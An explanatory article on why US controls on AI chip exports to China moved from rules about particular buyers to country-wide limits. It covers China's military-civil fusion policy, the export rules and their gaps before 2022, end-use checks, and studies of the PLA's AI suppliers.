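# Why military-civil fusion moved US chip controls from end-user rules to country-wide limits

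## What are military-civil fusion and end-user export controls?

Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad, and to whom. AI chips are processors, usually GPUs, that train and run AI models in data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell its most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, and for most of that time it refused licenses by default. Before then it mostly tried to block particular buyers, above all China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and let other Chinese customers buy the chips. In January 2026 it partly relaxed the country-wide policy, and it now considers some sales case by case.

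China has spent decades trying to join its civilian and defense industries. A common argument for the 2022 change is that, if China has succeeded, the PLA may end up using chips sold to a Chinese university or internet company. Judging that argument requires knowing what the Chinese policy is, how far it has got, and what a US export rule requires of the company selling the chip.

### Military-civil fusion

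Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is China's policy of joining its civilian and defense sectors so that technology, firms and research serve both. The idea predates the name and goes back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced a strategy of civil-military integration. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes that strategy as a way to get civilian value out of the arms industry. Deng wanted the state-owned companies that supplied the military to also make civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which would help the economy and make the companies more efficient.

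Hu Jintao introduced the word "fusion" in a 2007 report to the Communist Party's 17th Congress. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the new word as a sign of larger ambitions, because the older policy concentrated on defense technology while fusion meant coordinating the civilian and military sectors much more broadly. In March 2015 Xi Jinping announced that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University. In 2017 the party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and the provinces then set up their own. By CSIS's count, the term appeared four times in China's Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 and ten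 times in the plan for 2016–2020.

Much of the policy concerns military procurement. State-owned conglomerates have long dominated Chinese defense work, and Chinese leaders want private firms to compete with them for contracts. Since 2015 the authorities have put more military tenders on public platforms where commercial firms can bid, and they have tried to streamline licensing for defense suppliers, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS also counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion-related firms, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion, though it doubted that the funds had raised and spent that much.

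Civilian and military researchers also share laboratories. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao founded a joint laboratory with the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy, and its members have since fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to help find submarines. According to CNAS, several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students or do defense research. They include the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities with close ties to the defense industry.

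Deng's reforms mostly moved arms makers' skills into the civilian economy. Military-civil fusion under Xi continues that transfer and also has the PLA draw on commercial work in fields such as AI, drones and small satellites. The PLA's use of commercial technology worries American officials because an AI chip in a commercial data center can do military work without modification.

### What China has carried out

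American officials have sometimes described fusion as if it were already complete. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese law obliged companies and researchers to share technology with the military. CNAS looked for such a law and found none. The party's charter lists fusion as one of its strategies, but the charter binds party members, not companies. Legislators introduced a draft law on fusion in 2018, but it had made little progress by 2020. China's broad national security and intelligence laws do oblige everyone, in vague terms, to help the state. CNAS accepts that Beijing could force a company to hand over a technology it badly wanted, but doubts that this happens routinely. Chinese companies can also stall. When a regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, the company resisted at first and then supplied the data as paper printouts.

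So fusion has relied more on incentives than on force, and by 2019 those incentives had attracted few firms. That year, Chinese experts estimated that about 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Most had better opportunities in the commercial market. Those that wanted military business faced a lot of red tape, and companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licenses.

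These figures are now old. McFaul and colleagues found that private firms played a substantial part in the PLA's AI contracts of 2023 and 2024, though they call the record of the procurement reforms mixed. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) still describes a defense sector in which state-owned companies dominate and face little competition. It also notes that the party leadership was trying to spur fusion with another round of reforms in July 2024, which suggests that fusion was still incomplete.

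Two percent of a very large sector is still a lot of companies, however, and a chip seller has to know which ones they are. In 2021 CNAS thought identifying them was manageable for the time being, because many of the institutions that worked with the military were happy to advertise it.

The Chinese government has since become less open about fusion. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and the Five-Year Plans of 2021 and 2026 leave it out. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defense economy, attributes the silence to foreign criticism. His *National Strategic Integration* (2023) recounts how the government promoted fusion with trade fairs and policy documents until the criticism mounted, and then censored the term. Xi now prefers a phrase that Xinhua, the state news agency, translates as "integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities" in its report of his speech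 to military delegates, *Xi stresses enhancing integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities* (2023). Cheung regards the new program as broader than fusion, but the same central commission oversees it.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, collects signs that the work continued under other names. The party charter still listed fusion after its 2022 revision, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021–2025 plan has no substantial discussion of fusion, but in an appendix the province promised a separate fusion plan, which it has never released. The joint laboratory in Qingdao replaced "military-civil fusion" in its name with "applied marine science and technology". *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found that publicly traded companies were similarly obscuring the name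 of a state fund that invests in dual-use technology.

McFaul and colleagues are more cautious about motive, calling the reasons for the decline in usage unclear, but they agree that Beijing's goals for its defense sector have stayed the same. The surviving offices and the renamed laboratory are good evidence that the policy continues, but rather weak evidence of how well it works. The renaming is a problem for foreign sellers either way, because a name used to be one of the easier clues to a buyer's military ties. Some clues remain, since McFaul and colleagues found that private suppliers to the PLA often promote their dual-use products on their own websites.

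### How a US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses weapons separately. A license is the government's permission to ship controlled goods to a given recipient. Most exports don't need one, so how much the controls cover depends on what triggers the requirement.

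CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* sets out the main triggers for a license requirement, which are the item, its recipient and its intended use. For item-based controls, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, and it can require a license to export a listed item to some destinations and not others. A control triggered by the recipient is an end-user control. The best-known example is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organizations that need a license, usually refused, to receive US-controlled goods. A control triggered by the intended use is an end-use control, such as a rule requiring a license for an otherwise ordinary product because it will go into a weapons program.

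When a sale needs a license, BIS judges the application by a standard it has published in advance. Under a presumption of denial, the agency refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China*, a law firm's note to exporters, says refusal under this standard was almost certain. Under case-by-case review, officials decide each application on its facts, with no default outcome.

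The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its standard for reviewing license applications without changing the license requirement, and it did so in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, which is below the TPP limit. The seller must still apply for a license but has a better chance of getting one.

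### One chip, three buyers

Suppose three Chinese customers want to buy a powerful AI chip from an American company: a PLA unit, a university, and a cloud company that rents out computing power. Suppose also that the chip is on the list of items that the military end-use rule covers.

| Buyer | Rule triggered by user or use | Rule triggered by item and destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLA unit | Seller needs a license | Seller needs a license |
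| University | Seller needs a license if the Entity List names the university, or if the seller knows of a military end use or end user | Seller needs a license |
| Cloud company | Same test as for the university | Seller needs a license |

The PLA unit is the easy case because it is clearly a military user, and no investigation is needed to establish that. The military rule has carried a presumption of denial for license applications since BIS published *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) in the Federal Register.

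The other two are harder because the rule depends on the seller's knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (2024) requires a license if the seller knows, at the time of export, that the buyer intends the item entirely or partly for a military end use. A university's computing center might serve both climate scientists and a navy contract. If the university isn't on the Entity List and doesn't mention the navy, the seller may not know about the contract and so may have no reason to apply for a license. The cloud company may have no military customer when the chip ships, but one could rent the computing power a year later.

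The rule in the EAR section that the eCFR lists as *Regional stability* is based only on the item and its destination. To decide whether a sale needs a license, the seller has to know how powerful the chip is and which country it is going to, but doesn't have to investigate what work a university does. The drawback is that the rule also restricts sales to climate scientists.

The buyer's identity still matters under this second kind of rule. CSIS notes that BIS considers the end user and the end use when it decides on a license for a listed item. Under the military end-use rule, a seller who knows of no military connection can ship without applying for a license, whereas under the country-wide rule the seller must apply first, so the government can review the sale. Under a presumption of denial, this review makes little difference because the answer is nearly always no. When officials instead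 decide case by case, the review matters a great deal, and they again need good information about Chinese buyers.

### The argument for a country-wide limit

The case for moving from rules about buyers to a limit on the whole country has four steps:

1. Sellers and officials could not reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, because fusion had mixed them together.
2. Buyers that the rules did bar could get the goods anyway, through resellers, contractors and affiliates that the rules did not name.
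3. US officials could not adequately check where the goods had gone and who was using them.
4. So the limit had to cover every buyer in China.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, supports each of the factual claims at least in outline. It describes Chinese industrial policies that obscure which organizations and functions are military, unlisted Chinese firms that help listed ones get around the controls, and the difficulty of inspecting licensed users in China. It includes only one sentence on inspections, so that claim in particular needs more evidence.

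Fusion matters much more to the first step than to the others. Shell companies and blocked inspections would defeat a list of barred buyers even in a country whose army and private sector were entirely separate. Someone could therefore think American officials exaggerated fusion and still accept most of the argument.

Even if the three claims above are true, the conclusion follows only if a country-wide limit leaks less than a list of barred buyers, and by enough to justify the lost civilian sales. It may not, because a smuggler who can lie about the buyer can also lie about the country. The argument also requires that remedies short of a country-wide limit would have failed: longer lists, automatic coverage of subsidiaries, or a refusal to sell to buyers who won't allow inspections.

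## How did the rules before 2022 try to keep chips from the Chinese military?

Before October 2022, an American company selling AI chips to China mostly had to decide for itself whether the buyer worked with the PLA. BIS named some of the buyers it worried about and inspected a few shipments afterward. It built this system in stages from 2007 and tightened it sharply in 2020.

The United States already had country-wide license requirements for some chips. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) explains that sellers needed a license to send certain field-programmable gate arrays (chips that the customer can reconfigure) to anyone in China, and that officials usually granted it. That requirement did not cover GPUs, so only a rule about users or uses could keep American GPUs from the PLA.

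### The 2007 rule on military uses

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a military end-use rule for China. It required sellers to apply for a license for certain goods that otherwise didn't need one if they knew the goods were for a military end use, such as building or maintaining a weapon. The rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), covered about 20 kinds of product, including aircraft engines, lasers and underwater systems. BIS had proposed a list one and a half times as long, but cut it after companies objected that China could make many of the items or buy them elsewhere. A separate, older rule restricted sales of general-purpose microprocessors both to military users and for military uses.

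Under the 2007 rule, whether a sale needed a license depended on what the buyer would do with the goods. In principle, a PLA hospital could have bought a listed laser for surgery without a license. Companies asked BIS to publish the names of military buyers, since distributors often don't know where their products end up. BIS refused, saying a list of users did not suit a rule about uses. It also refused to limit the rule to what sellers actually knew, and held them responsible for what they had reason to know, as its other end-use rules already did.

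BIS also set up a list of approved buyers, called "validated end users". These were civilian companies in China that could receive certain goods without individual licenses once the government had reviewed them. The chipmaker SMIC obtained this status in 2007 and gave it up at its own request in 2016. In September 2020, according to Khan, the government told American equipment makers that they needed licenses to supply SMIC because it sold chips to the military.

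BIS expected the 2007 rule to require new licenses for only about $5 million worth of goods a year. In an April 2020 Federal Register notice, it reported receiving just two or three applications a year, including those for Russia and Venezuela, which it had added to the rule in 2014. BIS thought companies didn't apply because they expected a refusal. That is plausible, but companies with no reason to suspect a military use also had no need to apply. The number of applications therefore doesn't show whether the rule was deterring military sales or failing to catch them.

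In the same notice, BIS said it had adopted the 2007 rule largely because it could not see which products were going to China's military. Officials later blamed this problem on military-civil fusion, but BIS adopted the rule eight years before Xi announced that fusion would become a national strategy.

### The supercomputing centers

BIS assessed some buyers itself instead of leaving that to sellers. In February 2015 it put four Chinese organizations on the Entity List because of the military uses of supercomputers: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In June 2019 it added five more, including the supercomputer maker Sugon. The American chip company AMD had been designing processors with Sugon in a joint venture, and the listing forced it to withdraw. In April 2021 BIS added another seven, including the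 chip designer Phytium and the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

A listing of this kind is much simpler for a seller to follow than the military end-use rule, because the seller needs a license for anything under BIS's jurisdiction, however ordinary, and doesn't have to find out what the buyer is working on. But the listing restricts only the organizations that BIS has named, and BIS could be slow to name them. After listing three national supercomputing centers, BIS took six years to list four similar ones. The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in a 2023 report that BIS had listed Phytium only after the Washington Post exposed the company's part in Chinese weapons programs.

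Khan thinks the 2015 listings backfired. Cut off from Intel's processors, Chinese engineers built the Sunway TaihuLight with domestic ones, and it was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. This seems to overstate the listings' effect a little, because China had already built a Sunway machine with its own processors in 2011. Losing Intel's chips may have sped up a program that was going ahead anyway.

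Listed companies could also get licenses more easily than the phrase "presumption of denial" suggests. The committee found that between January and March 2022, BIS denied only 8 percent of applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved more than $23 billion worth of licenses. One reason is that for some companies BIS applied the presumption only to certain goods. For Huawei, the telecoms company, it covered only items that could support 5G networks. These figures don't show that the supercomputing centers got chips, because they combine all the listed companies and an approved license doesn't always lead to a shipment.

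### The tightening of 2020

On April 28, 2020, BIS published two rules that took effect two months later. One added Chinese military end users to the military end-use rule, which since 2014 had covered military end users in Russia and Venezuela but only military end uses in China. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies, and any person or organization whose activities are intended to support military end uses. A private company can therefore be a military end user, in which case the seller needs a license even if the company wants the item for purely civilian work.

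BIS also widened the definition of a military end use. Before, an item counted if it was for the "use" of military equipment, which export law defined as all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. Any one of the six is now enough, and an item that supports or contributes to one of them also counts. A test instrument that a factory needs for repairing military radars would qualify. BIS added broad categories of electronics to the list of goods and replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, where law firms post notes for clients, this rule would perhaps be the most far-reaching of the April changes, particularly for the semiconductor and telecoms industries.

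BIS asked sellers to check Chinese buyers more closely because, in its view, China's "widespread civil-military integration" had made military buyers harder to identify. Khan reads the broad definition of a military end user as a response to military-civil fusion.

The other April rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), ended an exception that had relied on companies' own judgment. The exception had let them ship certain goods to most civilian buyers in China without asking the government first, as long as they were satisfied that the customer and the intended use were civilian. The bureau controlled these goods for national security reasons, so they were more sensitive than those under the military end-use rule. From June 2020, sellers needed a license for these goods whoever the Chinese buyer was.

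The rule's reasoning resembles the argument for the 2022 chip limits. BIS acknowledged that many countries integrate their civilian and defense industries for efficiency and growth. But it said this made it harder for companies to establish that a buyer was not military, and that some governments were pursuing integration to obscure the difference. It cited export data, published government strategies and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted goods to military users, but gave no figures for any of these, so a reader can't tell whether diversion was common or rare. The rule covers every country in a group that the United States regards as a national security concern, not only China.

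Removing the exception was an early but mild country-level step. It let the government review each sale beforehand, but the general policy for these goods was still to approve exports for civil use. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as of August 2021 the government was approving more than 95 percent of requests to transfer national security-controlled technology to China. The change did not stop sales of the GPUs of the time, because they were not among the goods it covered.

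In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the list of military buyers that companies had been asking for since at least 2007. Its *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) named 57 organizations in China and 45 in Russia. Companies had evidently struggled with the April rule. BIS had received more than 80 requests for guidance, some about specific organizations, 34 in all. It had also received several hundred license applications in about six months, up from two or three a year previously.

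A public list let BIS warn every seller about a buyer at once. Previously, BIS had been answering companies' questions in confidence, so it could warn one seller about a buyer without warning that seller's competitors. However, BIS said that it could not list every military end user, and that sellers must still investigate buyers who weren't on the list. A buyer's absence from the list was no defense for a seller who had other reasons for suspicion. By 2023 the list had grown to only 71 Chinese organizations.

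### Selling an Nvidia A100 in 2021

Nvidia introduced the A100, then its most powerful data-center GPU, in 2020. Suppose that in 2021 an American distributor wants to sell a hundred of them to a Chinese university's computing center and ship them from a warehouse in California.

The distributor first checks the names of everyone in the deal, not just the university, against the government's lists. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Military End User List*, the license requirement applies if a listed company is the purchaser, the end user or a recipient along the way.

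| List | Who is on it | What a match means for the A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Organizations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, including the supercomputing centers | Seller needs a license if the listing covers the chip, as it usually does |
| Military End User List | Organizations that BIS has identified as military end users | Seller needs a license if the chip is on the rule's list of goods |
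| Unverified List | Organizations whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check | Seller can't use license exceptions, and must get a signed statement from the buyer if no license is needed |

If no name matches, the distributor has to consider what it knows about the university. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. If the university's purchasing manager writes that some of the chips are for a laboratory that designs torpedoes, the distributor knows about the military use. Officials can also infer knowledge if the delivery address is a naval base and the distributor chooses not to ask why.

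BIS calls such warning signs red flags. One example is a buyer's appearance on the list of Chinese military companies that the fiscal year 1999 defense authorization act required the Pentagon to compile. The seller must look into a red flag before shipping, but the flag doesn't itself forbid the sale.

The rule is hard to apply to a university whose navy contract appears only in a Chinese-language procurement notice. A distributor with Chinese-speaking staff and a day to search might find the notice. Another might search honestly in English and find nothing, and lawyers could argue about whether it had reason to know about the contract. The rule also relies on the distributor to search, even though the distributor loses money if it finds a military link. The ban on deliberate ignorance is meant to address this, but it is easier to prove that a distributor ignored a naval address than that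 it searched half-heartedly.

These judgments were routine. In 2020, nearly 98 percent of the Commerce Control List goods sent to China went without a license, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Many of those sales were probably innocent, but the government had not reviewed them beforehand.

Even if the distributor learned about the torpedoes, it may not have needed a license. The military end-use rule covered only listed goods, and Khan judged that these probably did not include GPUs. The wording of one category arguably fitted them, but AMD, which competes with Nvidia, classified its own GPUs as goods outside the Commerce Control List. A distributor that took the same view of the A100 could have sold it for torpedo design, unless BIS had specifically told it to apply for a license or the sale fell under another rule, such as those on nuclear and missile work. The military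 rule did cover complete computers above a certain speed, and a single A100 would have put a server over the threshold.

If the distributor had to apply for a license, it had to tell BIS everything it knew about the military use and user. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy could also review the application. Under the presumption of denial, BIS would probably refuse the license.

The seller has little further responsibility once the chips arrive, because only its knowledge at the time of export counts. The rule also covers transfers inside China, so a university that knowingly passes a listed item to a navy laboratory needs an American license. But a Chinese university that wants to help the navy has little reason to apply for one, and American officials are unlikely to notice the transfer. If the navy's researchers log in to the university's machines instead, the university hasn't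 transferred a chip.

### Chips made outside the United States

This example was unusually favorable to the regulators because the chips passed through a warehouse in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the A100, and if the chips had gone from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States, the military end-user rule would not have applied.

In a June 2022 study of the PLA's AI chip purchases, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that nearly all the chips it identified were American designs. The PLA was ordering chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, and the end-user rule did not cover foreign-made chips shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. No other country specifically regulated chip exports to China, apart from those of some field-programmable gate arrays. CSET concluded that probably none of the chips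 it found would have required a license from any government. Most were GPUs, which were uncontrolled, so many might have fallen outside the rule even if they had been shipped from the United States.

An American company's flagship chip could fall outside American export law if it was made abroad. BIS used two tests to decide whether the law covered foreign-made goods. One, the de minimis rule, measured how much controlled American content a product contained. For an otherwise uncontrolled chip going to China, the threshold was 25 percent of the chip's value, so a $10,000 chip would have needed about $2,500 of controlled American content to be covered. BIS did not count American intellectual property built into a physical product. This excluded the design of the A100, which is Nvidia's main contribution to the chip.

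The other test, the foreign direct product rule, covered products that foreign factories made directly with certain tightly controlled American technology. Khan thought the rule might cover some chips made abroad on American equipment, but it was hard to be sure because the regulations did not define "direct product". According to CSET, sellers in Taiwan and South Korea could supply the PLA without an American license.

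The Entity List had the same weakness, because listing a company did not by itself bring more foreign-made goods under American law. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, some American chip companies kept supplying it from factories abroad. Intel, for instance, could use its plants in Ireland and Israel. In 2020 BIS closed this route for Huawei alone by extending the license requirement to chips that any factory in the world made for the company with American equipment.

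This gap did not depend on military-civil fusion, which is called a "unique challenge" to export controls in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, a report chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A PLA missile unit could have ordered A100s from a seller in Taiwan under its own name, for delivery to a missile base, and the American rule would not have applied, even if the seller knew everything about the buyer. If China had abolished fusion in 2021, its army could have kept ordering chips the same way.

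The gap is therefore a reason to extend the reach of American law, which is possible without restricting every buyer in China. The Huawei rule, for example, covered chips made with American equipment anywhere in the world, but applied to only one customer. CSET suggested that BIS expand the military end-user rule to otherwise uncontrolled chips and work with the countries that make them to screen buyers. BIS could also have expanded the short list of goods the rule covered. By 2023, the corresponding rule for Russia covered every item under BIS's jurisdiction, while the one for China still covered only some.

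Much of what went wrong before 2022 resulted from how BIS had written its rules. This weakens the case for a country-wide limit to the extent that it rests on the old system's failures, because nobody had tried an end-user rule for China that covered GPUs and also applied to those shipped from Taiwanese factories. Such a rule might still have failed, because a seller in Taipei would have had the same trouble recognizing a navy contractor as a seller in California.

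### End-use checks

When a seller can't tell what a buyer is doing, US officials can in theory investigate through an end-use check. This is a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be, and with whom it said they would be. Officials can make a check before they approve a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there.

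US officials need approval from China's commerce ministry for each check on a buyer in China. The two governments reached an understanding on these visits in 2004, but its text is classified. China also requires an End-User Statement, a document about the buyer issued by the ministry, before it allows a check. In 2007 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring exporters to obtain one for most licensed sales above $50,000. The ministry was then issuing 500 to 600 a year. An Nvidia A100 chip shipped without a license would not normally have had a statement, so US officials had a weaker claim to inspect it.

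According to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, American officers can check goods in other countries for up to five years after shipment, but in China they have 180 days to request a check. The committee obtained data showing that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit. The report says the agreement governing these checks allows only one full-time officer in China, although it also mentions two officers who carried out checks between 2016 and 2021. They averaged 55 checks a year, against roughly 4,000 active licenses, or less than 1.5 percent.

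The committee wanted tighter controls, and the percentage sounds damning, but I think the small number is the lesser problem.

The 55 checks were not a random sample, because the Chinese government can refuse or delay a visit. A buyer with 100 days' notice can also bring diverted goods back before the officers arrive. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official whom the committee quotes, called the agreement "an invitation for diversion". Random, unannounced checks could reveal much more. If buyers had diverted one licensed shipment in twenty, and a visit always exposed it, 55 such checks would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one case.

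Even a prompt visit is better at detecting missing AI chips than at detecting military work on chips that haven't moved. An officer can count the servers in a university's machine room and compare serial numbers with the shipping papers, which would expose a buyer that had resold the chips or never existed. But the officer would need usage records, and some assurance that they hadn't been falsified, to learn whether the servers had been used for climate models or torpedo design the night before and who had logged in remotely.

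Before October 2022, the usual penalty for a blocked end-use check was a place on the Unverified List. A listed company could still buy most American goods, though with more trouble, and could stay on the list indefinitely while its government declined to arrange a visit. On October 7, 2022, the day it announced the new chip limits, BIS issued a separate rule that lets it put companies on the Entity List if their government persistently prevents checks. Under the accompanying policy, BIS moves a company to the Unverified List if the government has blocked a check for 60 days, and after another 60 days it starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List the day it issued the rule, which started the second 60-day period for them.

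The threat seems to have worked, at least at first. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after completing checks with the Chinese government's cooperation, and in August 2023 it removed another 27. It's unclear how much the overall pace of checks improved, because these figures count organizations cleared rather than visits made, and the committee's average of 55 checks a year only runs through 2021. Still, Beijing's cooperation suggests that some of the earlier obstruction was a choice it could reverse once Chinese companies stood to lose access to American goods.

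## Could sellers tell which Chinese buyers served the military?

The case for a country-wide limit starts with the claim that nobody could reliably tell China's military buyers from its civilian ones. That is hard to believe of the military's largest suppliers, since an American chip seller could easily find out that a state-owned missile maker works for the PLA. The claim is much more plausible for small private companies and civilian universities, which also win military contracts and mostly aren't under US sanctions.

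### Distinguishability

In arms control research, distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships because a battleship carries heavy guns and armor that a freighter doesn't. AI chips have low distinguishability because the same GPU can do military or civilian work.

Americans worry more about China's chips than Taiwan's, though, so the chip can't be the whole problem. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. It depends partly on how closely a country's civilian and defense industries are integrated, and partly on state-business relations, meaning how far private companies must put the state's aims before their own. A company with PLA contracts may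 already be using its chips for military work, and one that the government can pressure may have to do so later, even if it has never dealt with the PLA.

A seller can look for a buyer's military contracts, but it can't check what the Chinese government might demand of that buyer next year. If the possibility of such a demand were enough to make a buyer military, every company in China would count as military, and screening would be pointless. CNAS doubts that Beijing routinely forces companies to hand over technology, which is a reason to give actual contracts more weight.

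Kot's evidence mostly concerns how American officials perceived China, and hostility can shape such perceptions. During the Korean War, the United States embargoed all trade with China, assuming that anything the country bought would eventually help its military. The thesis therefore helps explain why officials might stop trying to tell buyers apart, but it can't establish whether sellers could have told them apart. The best evidence on that comes from the PLA's contract announcements.

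### The PLA's AI suppliers

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 PLA notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, combat simulators, translation software and data processing, but left out medical projects.

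At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations. Of these, 243 were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that don't report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors started after 2010, and more than 200 had registered capital (money committed by shareholders) of less than $10 million.

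The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions, so a seller who only checked names against the government's lists would have cleared most of them.

The PLA published these notices after the October 2022 decision, so they don't directly show what sellers faced before it. But Kot summarizes an earlier CSET study of 343 AI contracts from 2020, and its results look similar. Private technology companies made up about 61 percent of the 273 known suppliers, and most were small and recently founded. The two studies define private companies differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the private share has grown.

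Sellers could recognize some of the 243 nontraditional vendors as likely military suppliers. The category is based on ownership, and some of the companies in it are open about their military work. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. Xi'an Lyncon claims to make military drones that can fly in swarms. PIESAT, a satellite company listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, markets automatic target recognition and virtual combat simulation. An employee who reads Chinese could identify any of these three in an afternoon.

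Self-reported ownership is also a rather weak guide to independence from the state. iFlytek Digital had 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. Its parent was the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues still count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it reports no state ties, and they expect that many others in the category have informal or hidden links to the state.

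100 Trust, an IT firm with 266 employees in the coal-mining province of Shanxi, is harder to spot. According to Sun's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), it has clearance for classified projects and won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents. Sun, a China policy analyst, argues that the Entity List is a poor way to catch such companies because BIS tends to list organizations with visible military ties. If BIS does list a small firm, the owner can close it and register the same team under another name.

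Even 100 Trust was not really hidden, because the PLA published the ban on its procurement website. The PLA also publishes many of its requests for bids, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024. BIS could have read the same documents and listed more of the companies. The fact that most suppliers were unlisted is better evidence that the lists lagged far behind than that nobody could have identified the suppliers.

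Telling which buyers served the military was probably harder than it looks from these notices. McFaul and colleagues could only use public notices, so their data cover the suppliers that the PLA was willing to name. The data leave out companies on classified contracts, which a seller would have the most trouble finding. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing, and the researchers don't claim that their collection represents all of the PLA's AI purchases. The public record may also shrink, since Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registration databases.

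The notices also contain little information about chips. A drone maker can win a PLA contract without buying data-center GPUs, and a supplier that buys them may use them only for its civilian customers. CSET's 2022 study of the PLA's chip orders is more direct evidence on chips. The 2025 study is better evidence of how many kinds of organization work for the PLA, which sellers had to find out to apply the military end-user rule.

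### How much a good list would cover

Military AI contracts are fairly concentrated. McFaul and colleagues found that 25 organizations, less than 2 percent of the winners, won 23 percent of the contracts. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The leading state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts.

State-owned companies are further ahead by value. Among organizations with at least two contracts, they won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. Their average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for either other group. About a quarter of the notices don't give a value, so these totals are incomplete, but the gap is large. An export official with a short list of well-known names could have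 covered a good deal of this trade.

Making the list longer helps less and less. The last two rows below use the study's count of 1,222 organizations that won only one contract each.

| Organizations on the list | Number | Share of contracts covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The largest winners | 25 | 23% |
| Winners of three or more contracts | 174 | 45% |
| Winners of two or more | 338 | about 57% |
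| All winners | 1,560 | 100% |

A list of every repeat winner would still miss about 43 percent of the contracts, though it would cover roughly 72 percent of the money in the notices that give a price. McFaul and colleagues didn't investigate the one-time winners, so their study doesn't show how many were private or how many advertised their military work.

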